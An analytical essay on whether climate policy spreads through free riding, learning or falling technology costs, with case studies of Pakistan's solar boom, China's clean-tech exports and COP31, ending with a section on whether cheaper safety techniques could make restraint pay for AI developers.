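Melnick looked at American presidential elections to get closer to cause and effect. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 lowered the climate effort that other countries could expect from the United States, and Joe Biden's in 2020 raised it. If efforts are substitutes, meaning that each country does less when others do more, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Trump's victory and fewer after Biden's.

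Melnick fitted one line to monthly lawmaking before each election and another to lawmaking after it, and measured the jump between them on election day. After Biden's victory, the logged number of laws rose by a statistically significant 0.067. The chance that a country adopted any law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12 per cent. After Trump's victory the change was −0.009, too small to distinguish from zero.

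So there is no sign that other countries made up for American inaction in 2016 or relaxed their efforts in 2020. But the 2016 estimate is imprecise. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to +0.02, so American inaction may have discouraged other countries somewhat or led them to compensate a little.

The 2020 result is harder to interpret because governments were writing recovery packages after the first wave of the pandemic, and many were preparing new pledges for Glasgow. Melnick's line for the period before the election also draws on laws from as far back as mid-2016, although it gives the most weight to the latest months. If lawmaking slumped during the pandemic and recovered in 2021, the lines for before and after the election could show a jump that Biden's win did not cause. Adjusting for months and trends barely changes the estimate, but every country experienced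 the election at the same moment, so no adjustment of this kind can fully separate its effect from those of other worldwide events.

The results for Barack Obama's elections also don't fit the expected pattern well. His 2008 victory changed the direction of American climate policy, but Melnick finds no statistically significant rise in other countries' lawmaking after it. Melnick does find a small rise after the 2012 election, when Obama was already in office.

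### Learning from another country's effort

Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another whether climate policy pays. In the model, country 1 acts first and country 2 watches. Neither knows how large the economic return from a green transition will be, but each has some private evidence. Leaving aside differences in the two countries' size, each receives:

θ√A − ca

Here θ is the unknown return, A is the two countries' combined effort, a is the country's own effort and c is the cost per unit of that effort. The square root means each additional unit of combined effort is worth less than the one before.

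Suppose c is 0.5 for country 2 and its best estimate of θ is 3. Country 2 then prefers a combined effort of 3², or 9, and supplies whatever country 1 does not. If country 1 raises its effort from 0 to 1 and country 2 learns nothing from this, country 2 cuts its effort from 9 to 8. But country 2 may reason that country 1 would not have made the effort without encouraging evidence. If it therefore raises its estimate of θ to 3.2, it prefers a combined effort of 10.24 and supplies 9.24 itself, more than the original 9.

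The same news has less effect on a pessimistic country. If country 2's estimate rises from 1 to 1.2, the combined effort it wants rises only from 1 to 1.44, and its own contribution falls from 1 to 0.44. More generally, Melnick finds that learning outweighs free riding when the follower's optimism about the returns is large relative to its aversion to the risk of investing in policies that may not work.

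Country 2 makes up any shortfall, so country 1's effort adds to the total only by persuading country 2 that the transition is worthwhile. If country 1 could convey its evidence convincingly in a report, it would have little reason to build anything.

In this model a follower's cost doesn't fall when the leader acts, so learning differs from the price spillovers that solar power produced. A buyer in India benefits from cheaper panels even if the Indian government knows nothing about the German feed-in tariff. But news about the tariff can influence governments even when panel prices stay the same. An expensive policy failure abroad might discourage other governments while still lowering the price of a technology.

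The two effects can reinforce each other. If the pessimistic country's cost is halved to 0.25, it wants a combined effort of 4 before the news and 5.76 after it, so its own contribution rises from 4 to 4.76 instead of falling. Cheaper technology can therefore lead a country to respond to the same news from abroad by doing more rather than free riding.

### Beliefs about climate policy

If learning drives policy, governments should do more when people are more optimistic. Melnick first used opinion surveys from 2011 to 2023, in which about 173,000 people in 31 European and Latin American countries rated how serious a problem climate change is on a four-point scale. When a country's average rating rises by one point, its policy score is about 0.2 points higher on the ten-point index.

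The question doesn't fit the model well. In the model, governments learn about the economic return from a green transition, but a person can think climate change is very serious and still expect climate policy to be ruinous. Free-riding models, too, predict that a country will do more if its people care more about the damage. In Nordhaus's model, for instance, a country that comes to expect greater damage sets a higher carbon price even if it ignores harm to other countries.

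In a second survey, about 900 climate negotiators and scientists rated the pledges of several countries in late 2020 and early 2021. For each extra point of ambition they saw in a country's pledge, that country's policies were about 0.02 points stricter on the ten-point index over the next three years. Melnick takes this as a sign that optimism in one country goes with action in another, but it may only show that experts can tell which governments are serious.

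Individual cases show more directly what governments took from one another. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, campaigned in 2020 on a Green New Deal explicitly modelled on the EU's plan, and South Korean and EU officials later met to compare policies. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, made a surprise promise to cut emissions to 34 per cent below their expected level by 2020. Zuma never explained why, but observers thought similar pledges from China, India and Brazil might have influenced him.

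The Korean case is good evidence that governments copy policy designs. It doesn't show that Korea had become more confident of the economic return, and status or diplomatic pressure could explain the South African case just as well.

### Conflict at home

Aklin and Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments' climate policies depend mainly on who wins and loses at home. A carbon tax threatens coal companies and their workers but benefits firms that build wind farms. A government that depends on coal regions for votes will resist the tax even if other countries adopt one, while a government that depends on the wind industry may adopt it alone. On this account, countries could all tighten their policies in the same decade without reacting to one another, because the same industries were growing in each.

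Aklin and Mildenberger also argued that the record of climate policy contradicts the free-riding account, because governments neither match each other's policies nor wait for an enforceable treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that standard models of collective action predict neither matching nor waiting, so the record can't be used to test them. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

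Kennard and Schnakenberg have the stronger argument on the narrow question of what the models imply. Suppose, as in the earlier treaty example, that each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country and that cutting x units costs a country x²/2. With ten countries and no treaty, each cuts 1 unit. An election in one country then brings in a government that values each unit at 2, perhaps because it has weaker ties to the coal industry. That country doubles its cuts to 2 units, with no treaty and no change abroad. If its government also counted the benefit to the other nine countries, it would cut 11 units. Free riding therefore still keeps the country's cuts far below 11, even though domestic politics explains the rise from 1 to 2.

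Melnick's correlations are evidence about whether countries do less when others do more, which is a narrower question than whether they free ride. In the hundred-country game, every country free rides completely, but no country's choice depends on another's, so their efforts would show no negative correlation. Melnick makes the same distinction, noting that under-provision can be judged only against an estimate of the ideal effort.

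Still, Aklin and Mildenberger have a fair complaint, because defenders of the free-riding account should say what evidence would count against it.

### Do treaties change emissions?

Laws and pledges help the climate only if emissions fall. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in countries that took on firm targets with a weighted average of emissions in countries that did not. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used a similar method for Chinese cities.

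The simplest comparison suggests that Kyoto lowered emissions by 25 per cent of their 1990 level. But the countries with targets were mostly rich democracies, which might have cut emissions anyway. After adjustment for income and democracy, the estimated effect is a rise of 0.9 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly every country made a pledge under Paris, so the study compares 40 countries that set firm limits on total emissions with others that made looser pledges. By 2022, the estimated effect of firm limits was a cut of 1.4 per cent of 1990 emissions, also indistinguishable from zero.

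These estimates are too imprecise to show that the treaties failed. The margin of error for Kyoto runs from a cut of about 16 per cent to a rise of about 18 per cent. By the study's count, the treaty's targets averaged a cut of only 3.3 per cent, so the study might not have detected an effect even if every country had done exactly what Kyoto required. The Paris estimate is tighter, ranging from a cut of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent, so it is better evidence that firm pledges have not yet made a large difference.

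For catalytic cooperation, the study's choice of comparison countries matters more than its margin of error. If Kyoto's targets led European countries to subsidise solar power, and panels became cheaper everywhere, emissions could have fallen in the comparison countries too. The study would then understate the treaty's effect. The study also leaves out China, India and other large recipients of money from Kyoto's scheme for funding projects in poorer countries, so it can't show whether those countries later followed the early movers.

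The same method does find an effect for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used mainly for cooling. Countries with the strictest commitments reduced their emissions of these gases by about 12 per cent of the 1990 level each year, relative to the comparison group. The study attributes this to Montreal's system of trade restrictions and financial help, which can target an individual country that breaks the rules. Under Kyoto and Paris, the only punishment is that other countries might abandon their commitments too, which harms everybody.

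This supports Nordhaus's and Barrett's view that penalties work. But as with the original Montreal Protocol, the gases are much easier to replace than fossil fuels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of having an easier problem. Use of the gases had grown since 1990, so 12 per cent of the 1990 level is a smaller share of recent emissions.

### Telling the explanations apart

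Price differences between countries could help separate the effect of falling costs from the effect of learning. Governments in Europe and North America can read the same reports about electric cars, but in 2026 battery packs became cheaper in Europe and more expensive in North America. The more prices matter relative to information, the more adoption should diverge between places like these. But governments choose their own tariffs, and one that dislikes electric cars may be more willing to make them expensive. A cleaner test would use price differences that no government chose, such as those due to shipping costs or exchange rates.

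Solar panel prices hardly moved from 2004 to 2008, so governments that introduced solar subsidies in those years can't have been responding to a recent fall in price. They may have been copying Germany, meeting demands from their own solar industries or reacting to the high price of oil. Melnick's count of laws can't show which, because it combines solar subsidies with every other kind of climate law.

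Comparing countries after close national elections would test the domestic account. If it is right, countries where the party favouring climate policy narrowly won should soon differ from those where it narrowly lost, even when they face the same prices and the same behaviour abroad. This would show that domestic politics matters, but both kinds of government could still be free riding.

Testing whether countries' efforts are substitutes requires a change abroad that affects emissions without affecting clean-technology prices or revealing anything about the returns to climate policy. A recession in a large economy comes close. If efforts are substitutes, other countries should then cut emissions slightly less than they otherwise would, although the response to a single recession would probably be too small to detect.

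The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, together with the early end of the country's clean-energy tax incentives, is a larger shock but a harder one to interpret. Governments should become more hesitant if they mainly learn from American effort, but should keep buying clean technology if they mainly respond to prices. They might buy more, because panels and batteries that Americans no longer want could become cheaper elsewhere. Researchers could mistake this for other countries making up for American inaction unless they tracked the prices each country paid as well as the laws it passed.

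## Later adopters: what cheap technology changed and what it left alone

Pakistan bought few solar panels while they were expensive. Then, between mid-2023 and mid-2025, its households, farms and businesses installed about 27 gigawatts (GW), as much capacity as all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in the country. That estimate comes from *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the energy think tank Ember and the Pakistani research group Renewables First. Most buyers wanted to escape an expensive and unreliable grid, so Pakistan is a good test of whether low prices can bring in later adopters without a treaty.

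### Who bought the panels

The higher figure in Kizhakedath's (2026) headline, *Pakistan Solar Boom Adds 38 GW in Two Years*, is the total that Pakistanis had installed by June 2025, and about 11 GW of it was already there two years earlier.

Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity Pakistan has installed, because many systems are off the grid or on the customer's side of the meter. Chinese customs records show that 47 GW of panels had left for Pakistan by June 2025, but some were still in storage or in transit. A study of satellite images put the installed total at 27.5 GW, and a survey of 5,300 households and businesses put it at 33 GW. Renewables First combined these sources with market information and national statistics and estimated 38 GW. The true figure could be a quarter higher or lower, but the boom was very large either way.

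| Buyers | Solar capacity, June 2025 | Solar output, 2022–23 | Solar output, 2024–25 | Rise in total electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 16.9 GW | 7 TWh | 23 TWh | 32% |
| Industry | about 10 GW | 4 TWh | 13 TWh | 22% |
| Farms | 8.1 GW | 3 TWh | 11 TWh | 34% |
| Shops and offices | 3.3 GW | 1 TWh | 4 TWh | 39% |

About 18 per cent of Pakistani households now have solar panels. These households are mostly better-off families who could pay the upfront cost, and they are more likely than others to live in the countryside, where the power supply is worst. Solar power with a medium-sized battery costs them about 20 rupees per kilowatt-hour, compared with 40 rupees for grid power and about 120 for a diesel generator.

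Low prices alone can't explain why Pakistan bought so many solar panels, since other countries could buy the same ones. Pakistan's grid prices rose sharply after the European energy crisis of 2022, its import taxes on panels were low, and a generous scheme credited some owners for the surplus power they sent to the grid. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Pakistan’s Solar Surge*, also point to the power sector's debts, which reached $8.6 billion by June 2024, and to the glut of Chinese panels.

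But the grid's problems would probably not have produced this boom at the old prices. Power from large solar plants cost about nine times as much in 2010 as in 2025. If solar power had also been about nine times as expensive for Pakistani households, it would have cost them 180 rupees, more than diesel. Pakistan therefore resembles countries C to F in the ten-country illustration, which buy without a subsidy once others have brought the price down.

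### How much fuel the panels replaced

Pakistan's electricity use rose by 33 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 21 per cent, in two years, while its economy grew by 5.2 per cent. Solar output from these buyers rose by 36 TWh, and grid generation fell by only 3 per cent. So about nine-tenths of the extra solar power went to uses the grid had not been supplying.

Some of those uses were new, such as the fans and air conditioners bought by families who could not have afforded to run them on grid power. Other uses only look new in the statistics. When a factory burns gas in its own generator, Pakistan's energy accounts record gas use rather than electricity use, so the factory's electricity use appears to grow when it switches to solar panels.

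On farms, solar power clearly did replace diesel. The number of wells with diesel pumps fell from 1.2 million in 2022 to 480,000 in 2025. Jones and colleagues estimate that this saves 1.9 billion litres of diesel a year. But the total number of wells rose by 16 per cent, and farmers pump more water because pumping has become cheap. Pakistan's groundwater may run down faster as a result.

Jones and colleagues estimate that solar power had saved Pakistan more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports by February 2026 and could save another $6.3 billion by the end of the year. These savings are large relative to the country's fuel imports, which cost $15.5 billion in the year to June 2025. But the estimate depends on how much fuel Pakistan would have burned without the solar boom, which is hard to know. For example, a family that bought an air conditioner because it had solar panels might otherwise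 have gone without one. Pakistan's energy use other than electricity still rose by 2 per cent over the two years.

The extra electricity is valuable even where it replaced no fuel, since Pakistanis use less than a quarter as much energy per person as the world average. But it helps the climate only where it replaced fuel.

### What happened to the grid

Solar power has ended most daytime power cuts, but demand on the grid now peaks in the evening. When the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and fuel ran short, the government had to bring back evening cuts.

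The grid also has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. If those costs are 100 rupees, each unit of electricity has to cover 10 rupees when customers buy ten units, and 12.5 rupees when they buy eight. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder quotes a report warning that falling demand could push up grid prices in this way. Higher prices would persuade more customers to buy panels, which would raise prices again. This is a kind of increasing returns, but families who can't afford panels have to pay the higher grid prices.

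Pakistan's government now pays less for surplus solar power and has put a 10 per cent tax on panels. An expert quoted by the newspaper Dawn says that people are still buying them, and that policymakers increasingly want to convert plants that burn imported coal to domestic coal. Jones and colleagues expect many solar owners to respond to the lower payments by adding batteries, and so to buy even less power from the grid. Clean technology can therefore spread quickly in a country even while its government tries to slow its adoption.

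### Where China's exports went

Clean technology made up 6.6 per cent of China's exports in the first half of 2026, up from 2.7 per cent in 2020, according to Ember figures in Latitude Media's *China’s cleantech exports are widening the energy dominance gap*. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, finds that richer countries bought more than half of these goods by value in the first three quarters of the year, but that poorer countries account for 76 per cent of the emissions the goods will avoid over their lifetimes. South and south-east Asia alone account for 52 per cent, because many power grids there rely heavily on coal.

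Myllyvirta (2025), in *China’s clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2 by 1%*, explains the method behind an earlier version of the estimate. The method starts with customs records of what each country bought. For solar panels and wind turbines, it multiplies their expected output by that country's average emissions per unit of electricity. One gigawatt of panels that performs as well as Pakistan's would produce about 1.5 TWh a year. If the local grid emits 395 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average for China's customers in 2024, those panels would avoid about 0.6 million tonnes a year. For electric cars, the method compares the emissions from charging them with those of equivalent petrol cars.

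According to the 2026 analysis, the goods China exported in 2025 avoid 370 million tonnes of emissions a year. Manufacturing them emitted 170 million tonnes, which they offset in about six months. Exports in 2026 are on course to avoid 450 million tonnes a year, or nearly 2 per cent of emissions outside China.

Myllyvirta considers it cautious to use average grid emissions, because new solar and wind power mostly replace fossil fuels. In a country with an almost carbon-free grid, such as Sweden, the method gives no saving. But for Pakistan it may overstate the saving, because it would count all 36 TWh of extra solar output as replacing grid power, although grid output fell by only 3 or 4 TWh. Some of the rest replaced diesel, which emits more than average grid power, but some did not replace any other source.

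Estimates of how much China's solar exports grew in 2026 also differ. Myllyvirta reports a rise of 22 per cent over the first three quarters. Bhambhani (2026), in *China’s Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026*, cites figures from the consultancy InfoLink showing a 12 per cent fall in finished panels and a 12 per cent rise in solar cells. Together, exports of panels and cells fell by about 6 per cent. Myllyvirta also counts products from earlier manufacturing stages, which may explain the difference. Solar power accounts for more than nine-tenths of the lifetime savings from the 2025 exports, so the growth in avoided emissions in 2026 depends heavily on which count is right.

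### Adding clean power without giving up fuel

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not fall at all. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

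Much of the projected fall comes from the oil shortage that followed the conflict with Iran. Emissions from oil are on course to drop by 1.9 per cent, while those from coal rise by 0.6 per cent. Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that China's emissions fell by 1 per cent in the second quarter because oil use dropped by 9 per cent, even as coal-fired generation recovered. Some of this oil use may return once supplies recover.

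Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet about two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. If demand grows by 3 units a year and clean technology supplies 2 of them, fossil fuels supply the third, and emissions keep rising. Clean supply would have to grow by 3 units a year, 50% more, to hold fossil fuel use steady. It would have to grow even faster if cheap solar power led people to use more energy, as it did in Pakistan.

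Even very cheap solar power may not close an existing coal plant. Suppose a new coal plant would produce electricity for $70 per megawatt-hour, half of it for construction and half for fuel and upkeep. Solar power at $44 is cheaper, so nobody builds the plant. But if the plant already exists, its owner has spent the construction money and can keep producing for $35. To close it, the price of solar power would have to fall below $35, or the government would have to tax the coal or pay the owner to shut down. The solar plant also supplies nothing at night, so the grid may need the coal plant until it has enough batteries.

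Without solar power, wind power and electric cars, fossil fuel use would almost certainly be higher. The world's total carbon dioxide emissions grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, though some of that improvement came from lower land-use emissions. Emissions also depend heavily on demand. India can buy the same cheap panels as everyone else, but its emissions are still on course to rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026.

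### Sectors without a cheap substitute

Ember estimates that existing technology could already electrify about 70 per cent of energy demand. Much of the rest is in industries where solar panels are of little use. Pakistani cement plants use solar power for some of their electricity, but their kilns still burn fuel to reach the high temperatures they need. Electric kilns are possible but may not be profitable without subsidies. Even an electric kiln would emit carbon dioxide, because limestone gives it off when heated.

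Most new steel comes from furnaces that use coal both for heat and to remove oxygen from iron ore. Aircraft need a fuel that stores far more energy per kilogram than a battery does. Pakistan makes no steel from ore, and aviation accounts for only 2 per cent of its oil use, so its economy is easier to electrify than many others.

These industries lack the private benefits that helped solar panels and batteries through their expensive early years. Steel made without coal is much the same as ordinary steel, so a builder has little reason to pay more for it. A government or a company with a climate target could still pay more, and costs might then fall with experience. But these industries may not have early buyers like the satellite builders and phone makers who created the first markets for solar panels and batteries.

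Persuading countries to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air is even harder, because almost all the benefit is shared. Newer methods, which exclude tree planting, remove less in a year than the roughly 2 million tonnes that the world's fossil fuels emit in half an hour. As in the hundred-country game, even a large fall in price might not be enough, because a country gains by paying for removal only once the price is lower than its own share of the benefit.

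### Tariffs

A later adopter gains from cheap panels only if its government lets them in at that price. A tariff can also affect other countries. In the ten-country illustration, suppose A and B have adopted and C's government puts a 10 per cent tariff on the technology. Buyers in C then pay 77.2 instead of 70.2, which is more than the 72 they gain from it, so they don't buy. The world price therefore stays at 70.2, which is more than the 66 at which D values the technology, so D doesn't adopt either, and nor do E and F.

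Estimates by Helveston and colleagues suggest that tariffs on solar panels probably do less damage now than they would have when the industry was small. But battery prices already differ widely between markets. At average 2026 pack prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery costs about $5,300 in China and $8,700 in North America.

Companies also find ways around tariffs, at some expense. Kenya imported 3.45 GW of Chinese solar cells in September 2026, the most any country has bought in a month. InfoLink thinks Kenyan factories will assemble most of them into panels for export, mainly to the United States, though it doubts the factories can handle that many yet. Asia Society's *Can China Turn Its Clean Energy Dominance into Green Soft Power?* predicts that Chinese companies will send more of their exports to countries with low trade barriers, most of them in the developing world.

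Governments impose these tariffs largely to protect their own manufacturers, and Germany's experience shows why they worry. The European Union taxes imports of Chinese electric cars, although Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026) reports that China's commerce minister spoke of a "soft landing" in talks over those tariffs. Myllyvirta finds that most of China's clean exports went to new or growing markets, so other producers could maintain their sales. But if Chinese demand for solar power keeps slowing, China's factories may try to sell more abroad, and more governments may respond with tariffs.

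The EU also charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which resembles Nordhaus's penalty for staying out of a climate club. The charge makes clean production more attractive abroad, while a tariff on electric cars makes it less attractive.

### The dispute at COP31

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. For the first time since 2009, the conference produced no cover decision, the overall political statement that governments negotiate alongside more technical agreements. Governments disagreed mainly over whether to mention the transition away from fossil fuels, which they had first agreed to at COP28 in 2023.

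According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the final draft called for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035, up from about 22 per cent now, and for a huge expansion of carbon capture equipment. It didn't mention moving away from fossil fuels.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and more than 130 countries then refused to accept the draft. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They dispute the figure of 130, saying that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand.

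Neither count is reliable. Fewer than 200 countries take part, so the two counts can't both be right unless some countries appear in both. Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources and add up whole negotiating groups, whose members sometimes disagreed. The European Parliament is an institution of the EU, which is a party to the dispute.

Cheaper solar panels would not have settled the argument, because Saudi Arabia already wants them. It had almost no renewable power in 2020 and aims to get half its electricity from renewables by 2030. In September 2026 alone, it imported about 2.45 GW of Chinese panels. Solar plants with batteries can supply power there almost around the clock for about $70 per megawatt-hour, which is competitive with gas. A fossil-fuel exporter can therefore be an eager buyer of clean technology, contrary to the ten-country illustration, which puts such an exporter at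 the bottom.

But exporters gain from using solar power at home and lose when their customers do the same. Suppose an exporter saves $5 billion a year by replacing its own oil and gas with solar power, and would lose $20 billion in sales if its customers made the same switch. It will buy the panels and oppose a worldwide move away from oil. Cheaper panels strengthen both motives, because they increase its savings at home and threaten more of its sales abroad.

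Money was another source of conflict. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on climate finance and the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt to a hotter climate. Cheaper solar panels don't make flood defences affordable, and each rich country would still prefer the others to pay for those defences.

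The missing statement may not affect emissions much. Governments agreed at COP28 to move away from fossil fuels, but emissions from coal have kept rising. Alongside the decisions adopted on other matters at COP31, around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to reach 35 per cent electricity by 2035. This fits Hale's view that willing countries should be able to act without waiting for the rest. But the pledge doesn't define clean electricity, so a country could meet it by burning more coal in power stations.

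### The United States outside the Paris Agreement

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). In February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the country is still a party to the convention for now.

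The US government stayed away from COP31, its second absence in a row. In *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, Volcovici (2026) reports that American governors and members of Congress attended anyway, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections, and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement. If the United States has left the UN climate convention by then, it will have to rejoin the convention before it can rejoin the agreement.

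Other countries have kept buying clean technology since the United States withdrew, as one would expect if they respond mainly to prices. But the conflict with Iran also made oil and gas expensive, which gave importers a new reason to buy. China's exports of solar cells, batteries and electric cars were 70 per cent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and Carbon Brief attributes the jump partly to the conflict and partly to a change in Chinese export policy. These other causes make it hard to measure in 2026 how the American withdrawal affected other countries.

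## Could cheaper safety make restraint pay for later AI developers? The arguments

Solar panels spread to countries like Pakistan after others had made them cheap, and AI safety might conceivably spread the same way. The AI company Anthropic set out to start a "race to the top", as its chief executive Dario Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It aimed to show that careful development could succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

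Nobody seems to have applied Hale's theory to AI by name, so the comparison has to draw on separate literatures on AI races, product safety and arms competition. The closest published parallel is *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a Second Thoughts blog post from the early days of ChatGPT. It argues that new techniques could lower the cost of AI safety, much as cheaper solar panels lowered the cost of climate policy. But clean power can be cheaper than fossil fuels, and the post calls it doubtful that safe AI will ever be economically superior to unsafe AI.

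### Safeguards and forgone capabilities

Restraint in AI means accepting a cost for safety, and the cost is easier to lower for some kinds of restraint than for others. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and brings it 4, perhaps because customers trust the product more. The developer won't adopt it. If somebody else's research cuts the cost to 3, the developer gains 1 by adopting the safeguard, even without a treaty. It is then like country C in the ten-country illustration.

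Now suppose the developer could also build a system that would be worth 50 to it because it would beat a rival's, but nobody knows how to make that system safe. Restraint would mean giving up the 50, even if the developer had a cheap safeguard for its other products. In climate policy, adding clean power similarly differs from giving up fossil fuels.

A partial safeguard can even make holding back more expensive. If the new system would expose the developer to expected losses of 30 from accidents and lawsuits, building it is worth only 20. A safeguard that cuts those losses to 10 raises the value of building it to 40, so forgoing the system costs twice as much. If the safeguard removed the danger completely, the developer would have no reason to forgo the system. The choice is difficult when some danger remains, especially to people outside the company.

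Amodei now thinks that developers must invest in risk prevention and also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) likewise mentions both safeguards and developers' willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

One way to get a developer to forgo a capability is to offer compensation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the technology is worth 50 to the laggard, the shared discoveries must be worth at least 50 to it.

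### Does safety make a better product?

Hale's first condition is joint goods, which in AI would mean that safety work benefits the developer as well as everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect this. Customers may pay more for a safer product, while an unsafe one can ruin a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation. But testing and research take money and time, and a responsible company may have to turn down profitable work, such as some kinds of facial recognition.

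The market rewards safety best when customers can judge it and would be harmed without it. Few customers can inspect an AI system, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. Askell and colleagues compare this wider harm to the danger from faulty car brakes, which threaten pedestrians as well as the car's buyer.

Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1,000 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

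Some safety work therefore fits Hale's condition much better than other work. A coding assistant that never deletes its user's files by mistake is a better product. A safeguard against helping to design biological weapons mainly protects strangers, and an ordinary customer may notice it only when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, express this difference in a formula:

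s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, X is the computing power it uses for safety, and p is the performance of its system. A and α describe how productive that computing power is. θ measures the safety tax, which is the performance, computing power or time a developer gives up to make a system safer.

Suppose the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance, and the developer doubles performance without spending more on safety. If θ is 1, the odds halve to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety, so the odds stay the same. If θ is −1, the odds double to 18 to 1, or 95 per cent.

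Jensen and colleagues think θ could be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because people are unlikely to buy one that isn't safe. Even so, letting a car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways would make the same level of safety more expensive.

### Careful and careless developers

Developers also differ in how much they gain from safety, which is Hale's condition of preference heterogeneity. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) expects governments and businesses to be more cautious customers than the general public. A company that sells to banks may therefore have a stronger reason to invest in safety than one that sells a chatbot to consumers. Cautious customers could pay for safety techniques while they are still expensive, as satellite builders did for solar cells. The incentive is weaker when a company uses its most powerful systems internally, where outsiders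 can't easily see the risks.

But the least careful developer matters more in AI than the least willing country does in climate policy. If Germany avoids a tonne of emissions, that tonne stays out of the atmosphere whatever Saudi Arabia does. In AI, one careless developer might cause a disaster that harms everyone.

Suppose five developers each have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 95 per cent. If one of them has only an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance drops to 77 per cent. If the other four then cut their own risk by nine-tenths, to 0.1 per cent each, the combined chance rises only to 80 per cent.

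This calculation assumes that every developer can cause a disaster independently. Jensen and colleagues also consider the case in which only the winner of the race can cause one, so safety depends on which developer wins and how careful it is. In both cases, they find that disaster can become very unlikely if one developer has cheap enough computing power, because that developer can easily beat its rivals while still putting a great deal into safety. This result holds only if the prize for winning is fixed.

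Smaller subsidies reduce risk less reliably. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its competitors usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it. Hale's theory relies on keen actors to go first, so it matters how much keener they are than the others.

### Copying and secrecy

AI may have its greatest advantage over solar power in Hale's third condition, increasing returns. In the ten-country illustration, B would still pay 80 after A has bought. A published safety technique can spread much more cheaply. If it costs 100 to discover and 2 to adapt, the second developer pays 98 per cent less than the first, though it may still have to pay for computing power each time it uses the technique.

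*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that safety innovations spread freely to everyone. It also argues that countries that regulate AI early gain advantages that grow over time, partly because safety standards attract talent and investment. These advantages would give early regulators a private benefit that Germany didn't get from its solar subsidies. But the most capable systems also attract talent and investment, so a country that regulated heavily and fell behind might lose both.

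Rivals can copy a technique only if they know about it, and a developer has a reason to keep a technique secret if it improves the developer's own product. Developers therefore have the most reason both to adopt and to hide the safety techniques that benefit them most. A solar manufacturer could also keep a cheaper design secret, but it had to sell the panels to profit from the design, so buyers elsewhere still got some of the benefit.

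A developer may still want to share a safeguard if a rival's accident would damage the whole industry. Suppose such an accident would cost the developer 200 in lost customers and new regulation, and publishing the safeguard would make one 5 percentage points less likely. Publishing is then worth 10 to the developer, so it should publish if keeping the safeguard secret is worth less than that.

### Safety for systems that keep changing

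The cost of AI safety could rise even while researchers are learning, because a technique that makes today's AI system safe may not work on the next one. Solar power doesn't have this problem, since a panel made in 2025 does the same job as one made in 2010.

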